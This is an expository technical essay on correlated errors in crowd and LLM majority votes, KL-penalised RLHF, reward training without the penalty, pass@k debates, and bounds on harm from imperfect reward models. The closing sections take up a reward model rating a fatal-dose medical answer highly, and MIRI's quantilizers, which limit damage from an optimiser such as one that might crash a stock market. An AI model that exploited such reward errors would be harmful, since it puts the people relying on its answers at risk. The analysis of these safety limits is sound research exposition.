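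We can calculate how much error remains when people's errors are correlated. Suppose $n$ people each make an estimate, every estimate has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $r$. The variance of the sum is the sum of the $n$ variances and the $n(n-1)$ covariances, each of which is $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

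As $n$ grows, the second term approaches zero, but $r\sigma^2$ remains. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the same formula for votes, where $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$, and concludes that adding voters does not guarantee a more reliable majority when the correlation persists.

This leftover error is separate from bias. In the earlier example of a job that takes 20 days, the average of 900 independent estimates had an expected squared error of 36.01, almost all of it from bias. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because everyone has read the same misleading description of the job, the expected squared error rises to about 38.7. Asking more people doesn't remove the bias, which is the same for every job, or the shared error, which changes from job to job but affects everyone's estimate of a given job.

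Another way to describe the loss is to ask how many independent people would give an average with the same variance. The answer is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

| People asked | Worth, if $r = 0$ | Worth, if $r = 0.1$ | Worth, if $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.3, no crowd is worth more than about three and a third independent people.

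### Votes among language models

Developers often ask a language model the same question many times and take its most common answer. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper about a mathematics competition, uses the formula above to explain why this helps less than one might hope. A model tends to make the same mistakes on each attempt, so eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as only 2.6 independent ones. The paper also describes trying to fix this by telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. It reports that this did not work, and that the ability of the underlying model mattered most.

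Taking a majority vote among different models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which the best single model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. These errors were concentrated, the opposite of the scattered errors in Zhang and colleagues' propositions.

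How much can shared error hurt a vote? *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a simple case in which every model is right with probability $\alpha$. Each model has a hidden score on a question, and it errs when the score falls below a threshold. A fraction $\rho$ of the score's variance comes from something all the models share, such as how misleading the question is, and the rest is private to each model. With enough models the private parts cancel out, and the majority is wrong whenever the shared part is bad enough to make most models err. This happens with probability

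$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are each right 60% of the time, an unlimited number of voters would be right only 79% of the time if $\rho$ is 0.1, and 68% if it is 0.3. If $\rho$ is 1, all the models make the same mistakes, and the vote is no better than any one of them.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, compared this kind of model with 174,384 real votes by 28 language models on four yes-or-no screening tasks. Allowing for correlated errors raised $R^2$, a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, from 0.840 to 0.967. They also varied how many votes an approval needs. Setting this number according to how bad each kind of mistake is reduced the loss from 60.25 under simple majority to 52.50, even when the calculation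 wrongly treated errors as independent. But someone has to specify how bad each kind of mistake is, because the votes do not contain that information.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the problem grows as models improve. More accurate models were especially likely to share errors, as were models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. The paper measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, so their agreement on correct answers doesn't explain the result. The questions that good models still get wrong may be the ones with the most tempting wrong answers. That would make the finding less surprising, but a vote would be no more useful on those questions.

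### Models of a judge

A copy can also remove noise from one person's judgements. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on a personality test. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that predicted their judgements by adding up the patient's scores with fixed weights. Although he did not use the patients' real diagnoses to fit the formulas, on average the formulas were slightly more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Robyn Dawes found the same with a graduate admissions committee.

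The explanation is that a judge gives different weight to the same facts on different days, while the formula is always consistent. Write the judge's verdict as $J = M + e$, where $M$ is the formula's prediction and $e$ is whatever the formula leaves out. If $e$ is pure noise, with no connection to the truth $T$, then

$$\mathrm{corr}(M,T) = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(J,T)}{\mathrm{corr}(J,M)}.$$

Suppose the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.30 with the truth and 0.80 with the formula. If $e$, the part of the verdicts that the formula leaves out, is uncorrelated with the truth, the formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.375 with the truth. But if $e$ includes real insight, such as noticing something unusual about a patient, the formula loses it. The formula also keeps the judge's consistent errors, such as giving too much weight to an irrelevant fact, because they are part of $M$.

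Dawes later showed that formulas with random weights did about as well as models of the judges, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. This makes the models' success less impressive as a case of imitation. Much of the benefit seems to come from adding up relevant facts consistently, and someone first has to know which facts are relevant and whether each counts for or against.

### Small crowds of good judges

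When a crowd contains both good and bad judges, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) recommends ranking people by their past accuracy and averaging the judgments of the top few, as a compromise between following the whole crowd and following its best member. The paper is an early version of *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014).

Many people underestimate how much averaging forecasts can reduce error. In one study, researchers told 96 adults about five forecasters whose predictions of attendance at a film series were off by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on average. When asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would be, 67 of the 96 said 30.

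A faithful copy that picks one forecaster at random each time will have, on average, the forecasters' average error. Averaging their forecasts can do better, because forecasts that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. Suppose two people predict that 90 and 110 people will attend an event. If 100 come, each forecast is off by 10, but their average is exactly right. If 120 come, both forecasts are too low, and their average is off by 20, which is also the average of their errors (30 and 10). The error of the average forecast is never larger than the forecasters' average error, and it is smaller whenever the truth lies between two of their forecasts.

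If the five forecasters have independent, normally distributed errors and no bias, averaging all five forecasts gives a typical error of about 15 people. Averaging the best two gives about 11, and the best forecaster alone gives 10. So it would be best to follow the top forecaster here if we could be sure who that was, but past success can be a poor guide to future accuracy. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey for the second half of 2005. In the next half-year, his forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd.

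Mannes and colleagues compared these strategies on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. They report that a crowd of three to six judges consistently beat the person with the best record so far, and did at least as well as the average of all the judges. In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll says the method is meant for cases where one could ask 30, 40 or even 100 people.

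Budescu and Chen had similar success with 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 current events. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, they measured how much each person contributed to the crowd's accuracy and used only the forecasts of people who improved it. Their weighted average of those forecasts did better than an average that counted everybody equally.

These methods all need a record of how past forecasts turned out. Averaging also requires answers that have a midpoint, so a copy can use it to forecast attendance but not to choose between fish and lamb.

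### When the majority is wrong

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes an experiment in which most people said yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but they probably remembered only that Philadelphia is a large and historic city. Most also said, correctly, that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. A copy at near-zero temperature would answer yes to both questions.

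Giving more weight to confident people does not reliably fix this, because those who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as those who were right. Prelec and colleagues prove that even if everybody reasons perfectly from their evidence, and we know exactly how many people vote for each answer and how confident they are, we can't deduce which answer is right. They illustrate this with an idealised version of the two questions.

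| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Both questions have the same votes and confidence levels but different correct answers, so no method that uses only those figures can get both right.

The two cases differ in how people expect others to vote. Prelec and colleagues therefore ask each person to predict the vote as well as to answer, and they choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. For Philadelphia, people predict that 81% will say "yes" and only 67% do, so the surprisingly popular answer is "no".

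To see why this works, suppose 67% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 95% would if it were. People know these figures but don't know which case is true, so everyone predicts a yes vote between 67% and 95%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual yes vote is 67%, lower than the average prediction. By the same reasoning, on any question with two answers, if people reason perfectly but remain unsure, their average prediction of the vote for the correct answer is always too low, unless everyone votes for it.

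Real people don't reason perfectly, so the researchers tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. These questions are not a fair sample of everyday ones. For state capitals, they always asked about the state's largest city, which people can mistake for the capital, as with Philadelphia. They also picked general-knowledge questions that the majority would get wrong about half the time. The method would have fewer errors to correct on questions where the majority is usually right.

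The artworks show that a majority vote can be less accurate than sampling. Both art professionals and students tended to choose low prices, since few works sell for more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing a price above $30,000, while a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. A faithful copy of the professionals would be right about such a work 30% of the time, and lowering its temperature would reduce that to about 10%.

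An imitator trained only on people's answers has no access to their predictions about one another. A designer could collect both, but choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted has limits. People who want a particular answer to win can lie about the vote they expect, though Prelec and colleagues suggest paying them in a way that rewards honesty. If people's evidence is misleading, the surprisingly popular answer may also be wrong. With three options, more than one can get more votes than predicted. Choosing between those options with Prelec and colleagues' method also requires knowing how the people who picked each one expected others to vote.

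## How the KL penalty ties a language model to its reference

Lowering the temperature and counting votes both use only the answers people have already given. To add information about which answers are good, developers use a reward, a score for the quality of each output. Many also apply a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the imitator it started as. The weight of this penalty determines how much the frequencies in the original data still shape the model's choices.

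### The steps of training

Developers first train a reference model with cross-entropy loss on text and, usually, demonstrations. The reference assigns probability $q_0(a)$ to each output $a$, where an output is a whole response.

They then need a reward, $r(a)$. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one. Most requests have no answer that a program can check, so people compare pairs of responses, and the developers train a reward model to predict which response a person will prefer. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that asking people directly would cost too much, because training produces so many responses. The usual reward model, which *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) sets out, assumes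 that

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } a') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(a'))}}.$$

A response that scores 1 higher than another should therefore win 73% of comparisons. These rewards, too, depend on how often people choose something, but here people judge finished answers side by side.

Finally, the developers start a second model as a copy of the reference and adjust its probabilities, $q(a)$, to maximise

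$$J(q) = \sum_a q(a)\,r(a) \;-\; b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q_0).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, and $b$ sets how strongly it penalizes moving away from the reference. If $b$ is very large, the model stays nearly identical to the reference, and if $b$ is zero, only reward matters. A learned reward can be wrong, but assuming it is exactly right makes the penalty's own effect easier to see.

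Developers add the penalty partly to stop the model from producing nonsense that scores well. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give another reason in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Without a penalty, the model that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-reward output, or on several outputs if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and consider it a flaw even when the reward is perfect, because a language model should produce varied text.

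Whether collapse is a flaw depends on the task. A model that wrote the same story for everyone would be useless, but in the running example collapse means always picking A, which scores 1. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that in translation or summarising one may want only the best output, but they argue that a full distribution lets us measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor. The first argument is good. The second is weaker, because the most likely output can differ from the one with the highest reward, as it does in the running example, where B is the most likely and A has the highest reward.

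### How far the reference stands for people

In the running example, the reference model faithfully reproduces the distribution of people's choices. Real reference models are further from that distribution. They are trained on published text, which records what some people wrote and is a poor guide to what people in general would choose in the same situation. Developers also filter the text and select the demonstrations.

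Other models now write some of the material as well. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes reward training that began from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. This small model was trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been through reward training. NVIDIA's researchers also used 274,000 science problems that came with DeepSeek-R1's answers. They had GPT-4o check whether those answers agreed with the solutions in the source text, and kept about 25,000 problems after filtering.

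The frequencies in such a reference partly reflect another model's tendencies. Some of those tendencies may be better than people's, since reward training shaped them. But how often a model or a person makes a choice doesn't establish that the choice is good, and the formula for the penalty is the same wherever $q_0$ comes from.

### The best model under the penalty

The probabilities that maximise $J$ are

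$$q^*(a) = \frac{q_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/b}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a q_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/b}.$$

Each output keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z$ rescales the results to add up to one. To prove that this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(a) = b\ln\frac{q^*(a)}{q_0(a)} + b\ln Z.$$

Substituting this into $J$ cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

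$$J(q) = b\ln Z - b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. By Gibbs' inequality, the second term is zero only when $q = q^*$, so no other model does as well.

Here is the result for the running example, with each option's reward equal to its value.

| $b$ | A (worth 1) | B (worth 0.5) | C (worth 0) | Expected value | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
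| Very large | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 17% | 63% | 19% | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 54% | 43% | 3% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 4% | Near 0% | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 2.30 |

Lowering $b$ moves the model towards A, because the reward contains the options' values, whereas lowering the temperature moved the copy towards B and could not raise its score above 0.50. But when $b$ is 1, the model still picks worthless C slightly more often than A. Although the reward is exactly right about both options, the reference picks C three times as often as A, and this is the only reason the model still favours C.

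The order of the two distributions in the penalty affects the result. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also covers the opposite order, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_0\,\|\,q)$, for which the optimum is

$$q(a) = \frac{b\,q_0(a)}{\lambda - r(a)},$$

where $\lambda$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With $b = 0.25$, the model would pick A, B and C about 65%, 28% and 7% of the time. It picks C more than twice as often as under the usual penalty, since in this order the cost becomes infinite if the model drops anything that the reference does.

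### When a rare option overtakes a common one

Dividing the optimal probabilities of two options removes $Z$:

$$\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(c)} = \frac{q_0(a)}{q_0(c)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(c))/b}.$$

Suppose $a$ is better than $c$ but rarer in the reference. It becomes the more likely of the two only if this ratio exceeds 1, which means that

$$r(a) - r(c) > b\,\ln\frac{q_0(c)}{q_0(a)}.$$

A rarer choice overtakes a more common one only when its reward is higher by more than $b$ times the logarithm of their frequency ratio. B is six times as common as A and its reward is 0.5 lower, so A overtakes B only when $b$ is below $0.5/\ln 6$, or about 0.28. A overtakes C when $b$ is below $1/\ln 3$, or about 0.91.

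Because of the logarithm, the limit on $b$ tightens slowly as the better option gets rarer. If B were 600 times as common as A instead of six times, $b$ would have to be below 0.08, which is only about three and a half times stricter. But small differences in frequency accumulate over a long response. Suppose each word of a correct 1,000-word answer is 1% less likely than the matching word of a popular wrong answer. The correct answer is then about 23,000 times rarer, and with a reward gap of 1 it becomes more likely than the wrong one only if $b$ is below about 0.1.

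If two outputs have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, stress this property of the optimum. If the reference gives one correct proof nine times as often as another, the optimal trained model does too, for any positive $b$. This is harmless when both proofs are equally good, but when the reward leaves out something important, such as which proof is easier to follow, the reference's frequencies still determine how often the model gives each one relative to the other.

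Actual training can favour common answers even more than the formula implies. Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself that has seen a correct answer. Such answers tend to be of the common kind, so training encourages that kind most. In a small test with 100 possible actions, two groups of actions earned equal reward. Ordinary reward training with a KL penalty kept both groups, but self-distillation kept only the group that the starting model had slightly favoured, however strong the penalty was.

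### The reference as a prior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum as Bayesian updating, which revises beliefs by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by how strongly the evidence supports it, then rescaling. In their reading, the reference is the prior, $e^{r(a)/b}$ is the evidence, and the trained model is the result.

The reference picks A over B at odds of 1 to 6. If $b$ is 0.25, the reward gap of 0.5 acts as evidence for A and multiplies those odds by $e^{0.5/0.25} = e^2$, or about 7.4. A's odds become 7.4 to 6, which matches its 54% against B's 43%.

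This reading explains why the penalised model keeps the fluency and variety of the reference. It also separates what distribution the developers want from how they get it. They could reach the same optimum without any reward training, by drawing outputs from the reference and throwing some away. With $b = 0.25$, they would keep every A, 13.5% of the Bs and 1.8% of the Cs. Out of 1,000 outputs, this would leave about 100 As, 81 Bs and 5 or 6 Cs, which are the proportions in the table. Developers can also ban C instead of using a graded reward. After rescaling, A is at 14% and B at 86%, and the expected value rises to 0.57, as it did when a designer removed the three people who picked C.

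But the word "prior" can mislead. A doctor interpreting a test should start from how common the disease is, because that is relevant to whether this patient has it. The share of people who pick A has no such connection with A's value, and the prior reflects only how likely outputs were in the data. Using it to choose between options makes sense if common outputs tend to be better and the reward is too unreliable to use alone. When the reward equals the value, the prior only pulls the model away from the best option.

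The developer also chooses how strongly the reward counts as evidence by setting $b$, whereas in ordinary Bayesian reasoning the data determine how strongly they support each hypothesis. The same reward gap between A and B changes the odds between them by a factor of 1.6 at $b = 1$ and 148 at $b = 0.1$. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account so far offers little guidance on choosing settings such as $b$. It also doesn't explain why, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

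### Options that the reference never picks

If the reference gives an option zero probability, then $q^*(a)$ is also zero, however high the reward, because any model that ever picked the option would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference. In the example, a fourth option D worth 100 would still have zero probability if no one had ever chosen it and the reference matched human choices exactly.

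With several references, an option still gets zero probability if any one of them gives it zero. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that a weighted geometric mean of the references then replaces $q_0$ in the optimum. This mean raises each reference's probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so a single zero makes the product zero.

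Language models give nearly every string of words some probability, however small. Suppose the reference gives the right answer to a question once in a million attempts, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for everything else. According to the formula, the best model would give the right answer more than half the time if $b$ were below 0.072. But the formula describes only where training should end, and the model has to find the answer first. If the model attempts the question 16 times per round, it will find the right answer in about one round out of 62,500.

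### Training without the penalty

In 2025, several teams training models on problems with checkable answers dropped the KL penalty. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained base models (models that have learned from text but had no further tuning) with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. They compared training with and without KL terms on a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored best and trained most stably without any. The penalty slowed training and took computing power that they preferred to use for raising the reward.

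Hu and colleagues' largest model, with 32 billion parameters, answered 48.1% of questions correctly on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. DeepSeek's comparable model scored 47.0% after ten times as many training steps.

In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong raised the same 32-billion-parameter base model's score on the same examination from near zero to 50%. They explain that training on human preferences aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it began. A model that learns to reason at length will move far anyway, so they saw no need to restrain it. They also replaced the learned reward model with a check of the final answer, which makes it harder for a model to score well with bad outputs.

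Researchers disagree about whether to keep the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo among the systems that left it out, but Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also improved substantially. Skywork-OR1's developers tested the penalty and found that it pulled the model back towards the reference until progress on the AIME stalled. NVIDIA's researchers also started from a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but they came to the opposite conclusion. They argue that dropping the penalty suits untuned base models, whereas a model that already reasons coherently benefits from a small one, and they set theirs at 0.0001.

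NVIDIA's researchers also found that a fixed reference eventually holds the model back. Their solution was to stop now and then and make a recent version of the trained model the new reference. A short calculation shows how much this loosens the tie. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the next round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r(a)/b}$ again, so after $k$ rounds

$$q_k(a) \propto q_0(a)\,e^{k\,r(a)/b}.$$

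If the model from each round becomes the reference for the next, $k$ rounds with a penalty of $b$ would give the same result as a single round with a penalty of $b/k$. In the running example, four rounds at $b = 1$ would match one round at 0.25, and ten rounds would raise A to 96%. A model that stays close to its current reference in every round can therefore end up far from the original one.

These results count against part of Korbak and colleagues' argument. They had reasoned that reward training without a KL term makes models degenerate, while methods that minimise KL divergence without reward training work well, so the KL term must be the reason the combination works. But reward training alone now works very well on checkable problems. Their worry about collapse still had some basis. The *DAPO* team's early runs showed "entropy collapse", in which the model's answers to a question became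 nearly identical, and the team had to change another part of the algorithm to prevent it.

Even without the penalty, a model usually stays close to its reference in KL divergence because, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out, training starts from the reference and rarely runs to completion. Many algorithms also limit, or "clip", how much one round of updates can change a probability. With the usual limit of 20%, as the *DAPO* team notes, a word's probability can rise only from 1% to 1.2% in one round. At that rate, it would need at least 22 rounds to reach 50%. The team raised the upper limit to 28%, which reduces the minimum to 16 rounds.

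The reference also determines which problems a model can learn from. Many of these systems score each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in eight is correct, training makes that attempt more likely and the other seven less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from them. The *DAPO* team and NVIDIA's researchers therefore skip problems on which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, and Hu and colleagues removed such problems before training.

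### Can reward training exceed the base model?

If a model can learn only from its own successes, perhaps reward training just makes it more consistent at what its base model could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem if at least one of its $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $s$, the chance of passing is

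$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. On average, it solves 2% of the problems with one attempt and over 99% with 256. After training, it solves the first problem 60% of the time and never solves the second, so its average rises to 30% with one attempt but falls to 50% with 256. The model has become much more useful, but it can solve fewer problems.

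Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, using models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the average score with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

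With enough attempts, a model can guess the right answer to a maths problem by luck, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school maths questions. On 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

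They also checked whether the trained models fell behind the base model only because their outputs had become less varied. Raising a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's helped a little, but the trained model still fell behind. Adding a KL penalty didn't preserve the base model's range either. A model trained with a small penalty did about as well on its first attempt as one trained without it, but much worse when both had 128 attempts. This result counts against the view that the penalty protects variety, although it comes from a single setting.

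Their boldest claim is that all the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base models. The evidence for this is weaker. They collected 16 responses to each of two AIME problems from both models and found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's responses. Two problems are too few to support a claim about all of a model's reasoning.

Imitation did extend what a model could solve. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning outperformed its base model, however many attempts each was given. This fits the idea of an imitation ceiling, since the small model was now copying a model that made much better choices.

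The opposing view has had supporters from the start. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) called the benefit of this kind of training "a genuine enhancement" and not mere reranking. Yue and colleagues concluded otherwise, partly by testing models that the same project had released. ProRL, another 2025 paper, argued that much longer training can make a model solve problems that its base model fails on even with extensive sampling, according to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). NVIDIA's long training run in *Scaling Up RL* improved scores by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but these scores are for single attempts, where Yue and colleagues would also expect an improvement.

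*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tests the question more directly. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training in dispute.) After each pass through the training data, the researchers retested the model on problems the starting model couldn't solve, allowing 256 attempts at each. A noticeable fraction became solvable. They argue that training too long on problems a model can already solve lowers pass@256 even when the model has also learned something new, so a drop in pass@256 doesn't show that it has learned nothing.

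Some of the newly solved problems may be due to luck. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so another 256 attempts without any training would solve about 23% of such problems. The paper's second experiment is harder to explain by luck. The researchers trained a model using only problems on which all eight of its attempts had failed. On two whole benchmarks, the trained model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. Training on easier problems could reduce that total.

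A language model can improve on problems it has never solved. The formula for the optimum treats each question separately, but the model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a method it learns on one problem can make the right answer to another more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training has no effective way past the base model's limits, because the problems that most require new reasoning provide no successes to learn from. It proposes a curriculum as the remedy. In general, working up from easier problems can help a model occasionally solve harder ones, and training can then reinforce those successes.

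Researchers have also looked inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features connected with reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present by the end, and concludes that training built them from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds instead that training changed which outputs a model gives without reshaping how it represents errors in arithmetic. Both findings could be right, since they concern different parts of a model's workings. The 13 features might also have been present from the start but too faint to measure.

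*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that standard training cannot produce outputs that had zero probability at the start, but how much this matters depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. This fits the evidence better than a fixed limit does. Yue and colleagues showed that standard training of fairly small models often narrowed the range of problems they could solve, and they left open whether larger-scale training would change that. Training can reinforce an answer that the base model finds once in 300 attempts, but in practice it cannot reach one that the model would find once in a billion, unless learning from other problems makes that answer more likely.

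## What staying close to the reference does and does not guarantee

When no program can check the answer, the reward comes from a learned reward model, which will sometimes give a bad output a high score. Suppose it gives the highest score to a confident medical answer that recommends a fatal dose. Training on reward alone would make that answer as common as possible. With a KL penalty, the answer stays rare if the reference hardly ever gives it and the penalty is strong enough. The amount of protection depends on how large the reward model's errors can get and on the reference itself.

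### How much more likely a bad output can become

The best model under the penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r(a)/b}/Z$. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and $R$. Then $e^{r(a)/b}$ lies between 1 and $e^{R/b}$. So does $Z$, because it is the average of that same factor over the reference's outputs. Dividing one by the other gives

$$e^{-R/b} \;\le\; \frac{q^*(a)}{q_0(a)} \;\le\; e^{R/b}.$$

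*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) states this bound in logarithms. However inaccurate an output's reward is, the output can't become more than $e^{R/b}$ times as likely as it was in the reference. Here is what that means for an output that the reference gives once in a million attempts, with rewards between 0 and 1.

| $b$ | Largest possible increase | Highest probability after training |
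|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 in a million |
| 0.25 | 55 times | 55 in a million |
| 0.1 | 22,026 times | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | No limit |

The protection is strong at the top of the table but disappears by the bottom. At the weight of 0.0001 that NVIDIA's researchers chose, the largest possible increase would be $e^{10{,}000}$, which is too large a limit to rule anything out.

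Some developers instead adjust $b$ during training to hold the total divergence near a target, and a limit on divergence is a looser kind of protection. If the reference produces some outcome with probability $p$, a model can raise it to $x$ as long as

$$x\ln\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p}$$

stays within the limit. The unit is the nat, which is what KL divergence comes in when the logarithms are natural ones. With a limit of 2 nats, a one-in-a-million outcome can rise to about 18%. The divergence is an average over the model's outputs, so a model can stay within its limit by changing one thing enormously and leaving everything else alone.

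Huang and colleagues also find that the penalty makes learning easier. Suppose one output has a reward of 1 and several others have 0.98. Without a penalty, a model that always gives one of the others is nearly optimal, but people who judge its outputs will never see the best one. With a penalty, a model that drops outputs the reference gives gets a large penalty, so a model with a nearly optimal penalised score must produce the best output some of the time. They use this result to make use of existing, imperfect reward models, so that training needs fewer human judgements.

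### Quantilizers

A simpler way to limit the damage is to copy people but keep only their better-scoring choices. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system that does this, which MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor called a quantilizer. The designer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $f$. MIRI's example of the danger is a system told to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. If people very rarely do things that crash the market, a quantilizer will rarely do them either.

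In the running example with $f = 0.5$, the top half of people's choices is all the As (10% of choices) and most of the Bs (another 40%). The quantilizer therefore picks A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, and scores 0.60. With $f = 1$ it copies the distribution of people's choices exactly, and when $f$ is close enough to zero it always picks the best-scoring option that anyone chooses.

The guarantee follows from the definition. The quantilizer discards some choices and rescales the rest by $1/f$, so no action becomes more than $1/f$ times as likely as before. If each action has a hidden cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, then

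$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{f}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a),$$

where $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. If people's decisions cause a disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer with $f = 0.1$ causes one at most ten times in a million. The designer doesn't need to know what the disaster is.

Among all agents that raise no action's probability by more than a factor of $1/f$, the quantilizer gets the highest average score, because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as that limit allows. A model with a KL penalty scores almost as high. At $b = 0.25$, it picks A 5.4 times as often as people do and scores 0.75, while a quantilizer with the same maximum increase scores 0.77.

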